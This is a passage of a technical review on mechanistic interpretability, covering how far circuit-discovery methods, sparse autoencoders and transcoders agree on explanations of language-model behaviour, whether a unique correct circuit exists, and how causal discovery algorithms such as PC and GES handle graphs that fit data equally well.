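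Circuit size also complicates the contradiction between early and late layers. Of the 3,620 circuits that Mahale's program placed in the early layers, 3,107 were in the largest size class, while most late-layer circuits were in the smallest. A method could rank a few late edges highest and then add thousands of earlier ones as the circuit grows. "The most important edges are late" and "most of the edges are early" would then both be true. Mahale considers the two statements contradictory, and a regulator might agree, but they don't show that the analysts found incompatible mechanisms.

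Among pairs of circuits of the same size, 27.5% lead to different statements about where the behaviour lies. This average includes circuits of 5,000 and 10,000 edges, which all led to the same statement. Without them, the rate is about 45%.

To compare this with chance, Mahale replaced each circuit with a random set of edges of the same size and repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives the share of pairs with different statements.

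| Pairs compared | Discovered circuits | Random edges |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| All pairs of equal size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Both with 10 edges | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| Both with 500 edges | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| Both with 1,000 edges | 51.3% | 0% |
| Both with 10,000 edges | 0% | 0% |

Large circuits distort the comparison between discovered and random circuits. A random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every head and MLP in the model, so it always leads to the same statement. About 45% of the discovered circuits are at least that large, and their random replacements agree with each other perfectly, regardless of how the model works. This lowers the random disagreement rate over all pairs, and the discovered circuits appear less consistent by comparison.

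On average, the discovered circuits are more consistent than random circuits of the same size. The small circuits give the clearest evidence, because random sets of that size can still differ from each other. So the methods find something about the model, but not reliably enough for two analysts to expect the same answer.

Mahale also tested whether the circuits get the same prompts right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but their accuracy alone would produce nearly all of this agreement. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't different versions of one mechanism, as circuits with different edges sometimes are.

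This evidence is weaker than it looks because many of the smallest circuits may not perform the task at all, which would make them failed explanations rather than competing ones. The circuits' accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, depending on their size, and 51% is about chance if a correct answer means preferring the right name to the wrong one.

The study covers one small model, one task and one family of methods, edge attribution patching and its variants. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M but hasn't yet done so.

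### Across families of methods

*CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods from four families, also on GPT-2 small and IOI. It checked each method's 15 highest-ranked components against 15 heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit. EAP and two of its variants recovered 60–67% of those heads. ACDC recovered 13%, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage by requiring a fixed number of components, since ACDC returns a varying number of edges.

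CD-T splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both forward through the model. It recovered none of the 15 heads, yet its selection scored 0.89 on a patching test and a perfect 1.00 when Seth and colleagues set everything outside it to zero.

Twelve of CD-T's top 15 components were MLPs, and the reference list contains only heads, so most of the mismatch was unavoidable. The mismatch may mean that the list is incomplete rather than that CD-T is wrong. But the three heads in CD-T's top 15 weren't on the list either. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues also found small and highly variable overlaps between good circuits from ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, so low overlap isn't confined to one family of methods.

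### Disputes that shrink on inspection

In some disagreements, both accounts are incomplete. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, point to a dispute over small networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the group of all ways to shuffle five objects. Chughtai and colleagues argued that the networks represent the elements as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues studied the same task and architecture, but argued that the networks use an algorithm based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of the group's elements. Both papers had passed peer review.

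In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both papers had missed. The matrices rearrange a small set of vectors that the network has learned. Their account builds on this structure and combines parts of the two earlier ones. They tested it by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network, with less computation than trying every input. For shuffles of five objects, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, while the earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. This is good evidence that the new account is more complete, although the proofs fell short of 95% for more than half of the networks.

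A longer-running dispute is about whether circuits need learned features or whether a model's own neurons are enough. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) made the case for features by showing that circuits for subject–verb agreement needed either about 100 SAE features or about 1,500 neurons.

But Marks and colleagues used "neuron" to mean any single coordinate of an activation, including coordinates of an MLP's output. An MLP multiplies its neurons' values by a matrix to produce its output, so each output coordinate combines the values of thousands of neurons. It isn't surprising that a circuit needs many of these coordinates.

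Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, using the neurons' values before the mixing step. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. They then replaced integrated gradients with RelP, an attribution method that treats each nonlinear step as linear, with its strength fixed at its value on the current input. RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs, and it needs one backward pass instead of the ten used by their version of integrated gradients. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect circuit faithfulness, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the behaviour.

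Arora and colleagues compared output coordinates, neurons and SAE features within the same model, so the result can't be due to Llama 3.1 8B being more than 100 times the size of the model that Marks and colleagues used. The original disagreement was mostly about what counts as a neuron and how to measure its effect.

Arora and colleagues also reproduced a well-known result from cross-layer transcoders, that a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas appears to go from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin". Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand. The 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found using transcoder features in a different model. For five of the six groups, changing the group's activity altered the model's top answer as expected. Since the researchers knew which groups to look for, these interventions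 are better evidence than the match.

Features may still be easier to understand than neurons, even if they don't make circuits smaller. Human raters found features more interpretable in Marks and colleagues' study, but that comparison used the same broad definition of a neuron. SAE features also tend to score higher than neurons when a language model does the rating. However, Shi and colleagues describe a test in which SAEs with partly random, untrained directions scored 0.87 on this measure, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Because the score barely depends on which directions the SAE learned, it is weak evidence that the SAE learned the right ones.

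A more direct reason neurons and transcoder features can also give similar circuits is that many of the features are neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They labelled a feature a "neuron feature" if the directions it reads and writes both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Google's Gemma models, neuron features made up 6–37% of the features, depending on model size, but accounted for 58–83% of feature activity.

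Neuron features are common in circuits too. In all but one of the transcoders, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of an attribution graph. In a study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the contributions of the relevant neuron features cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. A graph of neurons and a graph of transcoder features may share no node names and still describe much of the same computation. This is less likely in early layers, where neuron features are much rarer.

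### Disagreements that remain

Transcoder features that don't match a neuron are harder to reconcile. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Of the roughly 256,000 features in one transcoder, only 20,400 had a close match in the other, and 12,600 of those also matched a neuron. They also compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. The whole transcoder scored only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The features that match a neuron did just as well on their own, while the rest scored about 0.05.

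Some of the remaining features are still useful. On a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase 76% of the time, while single neurons almost never did. In another case, a model represented "red" with three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things, and transcoder features combined neurons to isolate the colour. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses such features as units. Until someone shows that it does, a neuron graph and a transcoder graph that differ over these features really disagree.

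SAEs have a similar problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of features were shared between training runs of an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. The overlap seems to shrink as SAEs get larger. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92% of features had a match in a second run when the SAE had 512 features, but only 55% did when it had 32,768.

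*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) examines the features that fail to reappear, using 96 SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Most features turned up either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the unstable ones had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones.

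The unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Two runs can therefore identify the same region as used by the model but divide it into different features. Circuits whose nodes are individual features can still differ between those runs, and more training runs won't show which division is correct.

Attribution graphs built from SAEs add another source of variation. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) traces it to features that score barely high enough to be kept. A TopK SAE scores every feature, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and three features score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If a change in an earlier layer raises the third score by 0.2, that feature's value jumps from 0 to 3.1, and the second feature's drops from 3.0 to 0. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, so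 it predicts no change in either value.

Such switches are common. Across five pairs of public TopK SAEs, removing one feature changed the selection at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. Li proposes a "margin graph", which predicts the new scores and then selects the top k again. On one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, the margin graph cut the median error in the predicted feature values from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is as bad as predicting no change. The TopK rule causes most of the problem, since the standard graph's error was only 0.075 for a pair of SAEs that keep every positive score.

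The cut-off also makes graphs from different training runs look less alike than they are. Li rewrote the features of one SAE as combinations of another's, which reproduced 85% of the first SAE's graph by squared size. When Li used only the features that the second SAE had selected, the figure fell to 47%. Adding back the 10% of unselected features closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of the drop.

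Although the margin graph predicted the features better, it predicted the model's behavior worse. Li inserted each graph's predicted feature values into Pythia-70M and compared the effect on subject–verb agreement with the effect of the real intervention. The margin graph's average error was 0.285 logits, against 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change at all. When features switch at the cut-off, the SAE's reconstruction changes by more than the model's own activation does, and a change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancels the excess. Some of the differences between these graphs therefore reflect which of several nearly tied features the SAE happened to keep, and have little to do with what the model computes.

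## Is there always a single correct circuit?

Better methods could settle the remaining disagreements only if there is a single correct answer. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for each of its parameters. Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to circuits, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers use to judge explanations. To see whether explanations are ever identifiable, they trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate.

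### Every explanation of a tiny network

The main example Méloux and colleagues use is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. There is more than one way to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as `(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)` or `(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)`. They count 56 such formulas up to the depth they considered.

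Méloux and colleagues tested two strategies for finding an explanation. The first, "where-then-what", looks for a circuit that gives the right outputs and then works out what each neuron in it does. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 gave the right output every time. They labelled the neurons in these circuits with every logic gate that fitted their values. The same neuron can fit either an OR gate or an AND gate, depending on the cut-off for counting it as "on". The labels also had to fit the neurons further along, but each circuit still had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, or about 45,500 in total.

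The second strategy, "what-then-where", starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the patched network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network. They found 159 ways to map an algorithm onto its neurons with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm.

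The paper calls most of these explanations incompatible, though under its strict definition some could be true together. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a connection that has no effect. More seriously, two different algorithms passed an intervention test perfectly in the same network.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so spare capacity is probably part of the cause. Language models are far larger but also learn far more tasks, so it's hard to extrapolate to them from these results. The same problem appeared in a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, where the last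 few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Méloux and colleagues used fairly simple mappings between neurons and gates. More flexible mappings make the problem much worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, there is a perfect mapping between any network and any algorithm.

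One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A flexible enough mapping can then identify the input from its activations and compute the algorithm's intermediate value itself, even if the network doesn't. Another assumption is that the later layers can produce every possible output from some activation. The mapping can then always select an activation that produces the output the algorithm specifies.

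Sutter and colleagues showed this in practice by matching untrained Pythia language models to an algorithm for IOI with 100% interchange intervention accuracy. As training progressed, simpler mappings were enough. So the complexity of the mapping needed carries some information about the model, but there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear mappings. But this assumes that models represent information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes don't. How informative a perfect score is therefore depends on how the mapping was restricted.

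### Two circuits that share almost no edges

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 small. They first ran DiscoGP, which learns which edges to keep and sets everything else to zero. They then ran it again with an extra penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit, R:

overlap penalty = (1 / number of edges in the model) × (sum of σ(l) over the edges in R)

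DiscoGP learns a number l for each edge, and σ(l) converts it to a value between 0 and 1. Higher values mean the edge is more likely to be kept. The full loss adds this penalty, multiplied by a weight, to DiscoGP's faithfulness, completeness and sparsity terms.

This produced the two IOI circuits from the first section, which both score 100% but share only 4.1% of their edges. They share 96 edges, while random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmarks, pairs of good circuits shared between 5% and 11% of their edges.

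The circuits' components overlap more, at 64%. But each circuit contains around 70% of the model's components, so two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%.

Much of the difference comes from the penalty. Two ordinary DiscoGP runs with different random seeds produced circuits that overlapped by 18.5%, well above chance. Still, across 20 such runs, only 20 edges appeared in every circuit, and with the penalty that number fell to 11.

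The choice of target also affects how similar the circuits are. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with a loss based only on the right answer, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.06. With KL divergence across the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 0.34. They think the higher figure makes the circuits look more stable than they are, because some edges may be there only to preserve irrelevant parts of the output. But it also suggests that fewer circuits can pass a more demanding test.

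Starting from the 11 edges common to all 20 circuits, Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest subset that could still do the task. They found a circuit with just three edges:

input → first MLP → value input of head 10.7 → output

Head 10.7 is in one of the last layers. With everything else set to zero, this circuit chose the right name 86.7% of the time. DiscoGP couldn't find a good circuit for the whole task without these three edges. But when Chen and colleagues split the sentences by the order of the names, DiscoGP found a good circuit for each order that used none of them. They conclude that no edge is indispensable, and that a model carries out a task through many overlapping, partly redundant mechanisms.

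### A proof by counting

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why rival circuits exist. It simplifies the model in three ways:

- Normalisation plays no role, so the outputs of components simply add up.
- On a given prompt, each edge changes the output by a fixed amount, regardless of which other edges are present.
- The model's preferred answer leads every alternative by at least γ, so changing each logit by less than γ/2 can't change the answer.

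A circuit's effect is then the sum of its edges' effects. It can be written as a list of D numbers, one for each output on each prompt. Now divide the range of each number into bins of width δ. If there are more circuits than combinations of bins, at least two circuits must fall into the same combination, and their effects differ by at most δ everywhere. This is the pigeonhole principle. For circuits with s of the model's E edges, the condition is:

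(E choose s) > (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

where B is the largest effect that any edge can have. If there are many more circuits than combinations, some pair in the same combination must also have a low overlap.

The guarantee weakens as prompts are added, because each prompt increases D and the number of combinations grows exponentially with D. The proof counts one removable edge for each head and MLP. GPT-2 small has 156 of these, which allow at most about 6 × 10^45 circuits of any one size. With ten bins per number and one number per prompt, 46 prompts give more combinations than circuits, so the guarantee no longer holds. The graph in the experiments is finer and allows far more circuits, but matching the model's whole vocabulary would add about 50,000 numbers to D for each prompt.

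Falling into the same bins also shows only that two circuits resemble each other, and two useless circuits could do that too. The proof therefore has to assume that both circuits are close to the full model. The theorem as stated even assumes that a matching pair with low overlap exists. The theorem explains how rival circuits could arise, but the evidence that real models have them comes from the experiments.

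### Does the intact model use these circuits?

If a circuit performs a task with everything else set to zero, its edges can do the task, but the full model may do it another way. Researchers have even pruned networks into working circuits for nonsense tasks.

The two large IOI circuits may not be independent mechanisms running side by side. If they were, removing one should leave the other working. Removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second one's edges and the rest of the model intact, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. Either both circuits depend on the few edges they share, or the second works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

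The three-edge circuit is a clearer case. Its only head receives no query or key input, so where it attends can't depend on the words in the sentence. It can only pass on a blend of all the words, in which "John" counts twice and "Mary" once. If the head makes each name in the blend less likely, it lowers "John" more than "Mary", so "Mary", the correct name, ends up more likely. Wang and colleagues describe a very different mechanism, in which S-inhibition heads control where the name movers attend by changing their queries.

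The full model doesn't need the three-edge route either. Cutting any one edge breaks the route, but accuracy stays at 99.8% or higher. Cutting two or more lowers accuracy to about 31%. Losing the route can't explain that drop, because one cut already breaks the route. The edges must matter in combination with other parts of the model.

Circuits found by hand can have the same problem. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests Wang and colleagues' circuit on sentences that repeat the indirect object's name as well as the subject's. The isolated circuit does better than the full model, partly because the researchers removed some of the inputs to its duplicate-token heads. In the circuit, these heads receive only the second mention of the subject, whereas in the full model they also receive the extra mentions of the indirect object, which can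 interfere.

### Different edges, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found many circuits for one task, but concluded that the circuits describe a single mechanism. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C, and has to answer D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three sets of prompts for each condition in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

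Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model. Circuits from the same band consistently overlapped slightly more, by 0.01 to 0.03. This could suggest that the models have special circuitry for rare words.

To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one band. The added edges improved accuracy on the other bands by 81–97% as much as on their own, which suggests that they weren't specialized for that band.

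The edges common to all five conditions retained 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges found in three or four of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in the four larger models. So ACDC seems to leave out different edges from a largely shared set. Repeated runs on the same band varied in the same way. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three runs, but each circuit worked about as well on the other runs' prompts as on its own.

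They also tested the full model by copying its internal state at the final position from one prompt to another, both within and across bands. In the four larger models, the output matched the copied state at least 94% of the time in both cases. This test doesn't depend on ACDC's choices, but the copying worked best in late layers, such as layer 11 of 12, where the model may already have computed the answer. The result is therefore good evidence that the model represents the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but weaker evidence that it computes the answer in the same way.

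The small transformers with two rules, described in the first section, served as a positive control and showed that these tests can detect a large difference. The tests might still miss subtler ones. For example, ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all positions at once, so its circuits wouldn't show whether two bands use the same edge at different positions.

The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable either. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands scored 72% on the rarer words. The rare-word circuits were larger, which may explain the gap. In a second task, subject–verb agreement, the gap was reversed in four of the five models.

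How researchers score a circuit can hide whether its edges are sufficient. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, including edges that aren't in the circuit. For the edges common to all five conditions, keeping these extra edges raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, where it rose from about 12% to 97%. Chen and colleagues kept only the selected edges, so extra edges don't explain their results.

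Bayat Makou and colleagues make a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues. Their results show that ACDC is unstable and that many sets of edges can pass the same test. They don't claim to have shown that the model contains several independent pathways. Showing that would require ablating several circuits and seeing what still works.

### Groups of neurons

The same question arises for neurons. When Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) asks how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary. Yavuz chose groups of 12 neurons in smaller models to make it possible to test all 4,096 subsets of each group.

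The main test used two-step questions, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to France's capital. Yavuz overwrote the neurons with their values from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer ("France") above the final one ("Paris"). Overwriting between one and eight neurons was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

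These subsets needn't be separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects were mostly additive, and that alone can produce the result. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 logits and each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.5. Any five of them will change the answer, so you can find many pairs of subsets that share no neurons, even though all 12 contribute to the same total. If the lead is 4 logits, changing the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap.

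The results fit this explanation. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. This is only suggestive, since Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how much the type of ablation matters. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital-city questions had almost no effect. The neurons' values were nearly constant across questions, so they seem to supply a signal the model needs in general rather than information about a particular country.

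### Equally good circuits with different mistakes

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different circuits are largely interchangeable. If so, it is surprising that the circuits in Mahale's study barely agreed beyond chance on which prompts they got right.

Differences in the circuits' quality probably explain some of this. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit that Bayat Makou and colleagues compared kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, while some of Mahale's performed at about chance. The method may matter too. Mahale used a family of methods that includes EAP-IG. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried EAP-IG with the same number of edges as their ACDC circuits, it recovered only 2–15% of the larger models' accuracy. Mahale also varied the corrupted sentences and the type of ablation, while Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly varied the tokens.

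The results may also be closer than they seem. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples, but they don't correct for chance. Their circuits had average accuracies of 88–96%. If two circuits make completely unrelated mistakes, they still agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

- at 88% accuracy: 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79
- at 96% accuracy: 0.96² + 0.04² = 0.92

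So the reported agreement is roughly what we would expect if the mistakes were unrelated. Two circuits could capture the same mechanism and still fail on different prompts because they are missing different edges. In that case, a circuit could explain reasonably well how the model gets answers right, even if it is poor at predicting when the model gets them wrong.

A fairer comparison would run the transfer tests only on those of Mahale's circuits that perform nearly as well as the full model, after matching them for size. If these circuits still failed on each other's inputs, the case for a single underlying mechanism would be much weaker.

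### When to choose and when to report a set

Whether several valid explanations are a problem depends partly on how they will be used. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who wants to predict or control a model may need only an explanation that works. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem. One extra node is a weak reason to reject an explanation completely different from the smallest one, and in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, simplicity didn't narrow the explanations to one.

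When circuits perform equally well, work on each other's inputs and make the same predictions about the intact model, the researcher should report all of them. Causal discovery researchers already do this by reporting Markov equivalence classes, which are sets of causal graphs that can't be distinguished using the data. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the circuit-finding method at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This removes a lot of noise, but if two routes are interchangeable and each appears in half of the runs, a strict majority rule drops both. Researchers can avoid this by reporting how often each edge appears and which edges replace one another.

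A disagreement needs to be resolved when the accounts predict different results for an experiment on the intact model. For example, they might disagree about whether a unit holds a + b or b + c, or whether a model copies its answer from the prompt or recalls it from a memorised table. Disagreements about whether a circuit is the only one, or whether the model depends on it, also need resolving. Wang and colleagues' account is compatible with the claim that these three edges can do IOI, but not with the claim that GPT-2 small does IOI through them. Cutting one of the edges is enough to show that the second claim is wrong.

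## How does causal discovery compare algorithms that return different graphs?

Researchers in causal discovery compared algorithms for inferring causes from data long before anyone looked for circuits in language models. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019) explain in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* that experiments can reveal causes but are often difficult or impossible to carry out. A causal discovery algorithm therefore usually starts from a table of observations. It returns a directed acyclic graph, in which an arrow means that one variable directly causes another and no chain of arrows forms a loop.

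Two classic algorithms, PC and GES, approach the problem from opposite ends. PC starts with every possible edge and deletes some, while GES starts with no edges and adds them. A made-up example with four variables shows how both work. For each of many fields, someone has measured rain, irrigation (which runs on a fixed timer, so it doesn't depend on the rain), soil moisture and plant growth. The true causes are:

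moisture = rain + irrigation + noise

growth = moisture + noise

Each quantity is a deviation from its average, and rain, irrigation and the two noise terms each have a variance of 1. The true graph is rain → moisture ← irrigation, plus moisture → growth.

### PC: delete edges by testing for independence

PC takes its name from its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, describe the procedure, which runs as follows on the four variables:

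1. Join every pair of variables, which gives six edges.
2. Test each pair for independence. Rain and irrigation are uncorrelated, so PC deletes the edge between them. It also records that it held nothing else constant in that test.
3. Repeat the tests with other variables held constant. Rain and growth have a correlation of 0.5, but among fields with the same moisture their correlation is zero. PC deletes that edge and records "moisture" as the variable that separated them. It does the same for irrigation and growth. The three remaining edges join moisture to each of the other variables.
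4. Look for colliders, which are variables with two arrows pointing into them. Rain and irrigation each have an edge to moisture but none to each other. If moisture caused both of them, or passed an effect from one to the other, they would be correlated until PC held moisture constant. They were independent without that, so moisture must be their common effect: rain → moisture ← irrigation.
5. Orient any other edge that can point only one way. An arrow from growth to moisture would create another collider, rain → moisture ← growth. But PC had to hold moisture constant to separate rain from growth, so moisture can't be a collider between them. The arrow must run from moisture to growth.

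PC has recovered the true graph without an experiment.

### Graphs that observations cannot separate

It could not have done so without the irrigation data. With only rain, moisture and growth, PC deletes the edge between rain and growth and is left with two edges that it can't orient. Three graphs fit:

- rain → moisture → growth
- rain ← moisture → growth
- rain ← moisture ← growth

The graphs rain → moisture → growth, rain ← moisture ← growth, and rain ← moisture → growth all imply that rain and growth are correlated but become independent once moisture is held constant. They therefore belong to one Markov equivalence class, and no test of independence can tell them apart. The collider rain → moisture ← growth is outside the class because it implies that rain and growth are independent but become correlated once moisture is held constant. In general, two graphs are Markov equivalent if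 they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no edge between them.

Graphs in the same class can imply completely different effects for the same intervention. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives the example of a chain X → Y → W with effects b and c. Forcing X up by one unit raises W by b × c if the chain is correct, but doesn't change W if either of the other two graphs in the class is correct. A larger sample doesn't help identify the correct graph, because with Gaussian noise all three can produce exactly the same distribution of data.

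Stronger assumptions can help choose between graphs that fit the data equally well. If the noise isn't Gaussian, its shape can reveal the direction of the arrows. Researchers can also assume that all the noise terms have equal variance. In the chain, variance then increases from cause to effect, so the variable with the lowest variance must come first. But Ni points out that recording rain in inches instead of millimetres changes its variance and could change the answer. A researcher has reason to believe the arrows only if they believe the assumption used to direct them.

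### GES: search for the graph with the best score

GES (greedy equivalence search) gives every candidate graph a score and looks for the highest. Nazaret and Blei (2025), in *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search*, describe the usual choice, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

score = log-likelihood − (α/2) × log(n) × number of edges

The log-likelihood measures how well the graph fits the data, n is the number of observations, and α is normally 1. With 1,000 fields, each edge costs ½ × log(1,000), or about 3.5. An edge has to improve the fit by more than that to be worth adding. For linear relationships with Gaussian noise, adding an arrow into a variable improves the fit by:

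(n/2) × log(unexplained variance before / unexplained variance after)

Suppose the correlations in the sample match the equations exactly. In its forward phase, GES starts with an empty graph and compares every edge it could add:

| First edge | Improvement in fit | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| moisture–growth | 693.1 | +689.7 |
| rain–moisture | 202.7 | +199.3 |
| irrigation–moisture | 202.7 | +199.3 |
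| rain–growth | 143.8 | +140.4 |
| irrigation–growth | 143.8 | +140.4 |
| rain–irrigation | 0 | −3.5 |

GES adds the edge moisture–growth and leaves it without an arrow because both directions have the same score. Rain–moisture and irrigation–moisture tie for the next step, so suppose GES adds rain–moisture.

Adding an edge between irrigation and moisture now raises the score by 343.1 if both rain and irrigation point into moisture, because rain has already explained part of the variance and irrigation explains half of what is left. Without that collider, the edge raises the score by only 199.3. GES therefore picks the collider, which also orients the moisture–growth edge toward growth. Any further edge would add a penalty of 3.5 and explain no more variance, so the forward phase ends.

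In the backward phase, GES deletes edges as long as doing so raises the score. Here there is nothing to delete. But suppose rain affects growth by two routes, through moisture and through nutrients it washes into the soil, with every effect and noise variance equal to 1. GES first joins moisture and nutrients to growth. The third edge it adds runs directly between rain and growth, because they are strongly correlated and neither route from rain is complete yet. Once both routes are complete, the direct edge explains nothing, so deleting it raises the score by removing its penalty.

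In *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search*, Chickering (2002) proved the result behind GES's main guarantee, which is that this kind of two-phase search ends at the right equivalence class with unlimited data. The forward phase only has to reach a graph that leaves out no real dependence. *Selective Greedy Equivalence Search* (2015) notes that, in theory, one could skip the forward phase and start deleting from a graph with every edge.

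### What both algorithms assume

PC and GES require the data to include all common causes. If an unmeasured difference in soil type affected both moisture and growth, some of their correlation would come from soil type rather than from moisture's effect on growth. Averin and colleagues show that PC will draw an edge between two variables that are related only through a hidden common cause. FCI, an extension of PC, allows for hidden common causes, but its graphs often don't show whether an edge reflects a direct cause or a hidden one.

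Both algorithms also rely on the causal faithfulness assumption, that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph. Suppose a unit of rain raises growth by one unit through moisture but also lowers it by one unit because rainy fields get less sun. The effects cancel, so rain and growth are uncorrelated, and PC deletes a real edge. Exact cancellation is unlikely in most natural systems, but with limited data, effects that nearly cancel are enough to cause the same error.

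### How they go wrong on limited data

PC can fail in the same way when effects are weak. Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *How PC-based Methods Err*, give the example of a chain X → Y → Z in which each effect is 0.2, so the effect of X on Z is only 0.04. With 1,000 observations and the usual 5% threshold, a standard correlation test would miss that effect about three times in four. PC would then delete the edge between X and Z without holding Y constant, and conclude that Y is a collider, caused by both X and Z. The resulting graph would connect the right pairs but reverse the arrow between Y and Z, and nothing in the tests PC ran would reveal the error.

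In the field example, suppose PC misses the correlation between rain and growth. It records that it separated them without holding moisture constant, so in step 4 it finds a second collider, rain → moisture ← growth. Missing the correlation between rain and growth has therefore reversed the arrow between moisture and growth. In a larger graph, PC would use the reversed arrow to orient other edges.

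Early mistakes also make PC sensitive to the order in which the variables are listed. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (2012) shows that PC can orient the same edge in both directions. In one widely used implementation, the later orientation overwrote the earlier one. A later variant, stable PC, updates the graph only after finishing all the tests with a given number of variables held constant, so the order no longer affects which edges it keeps.

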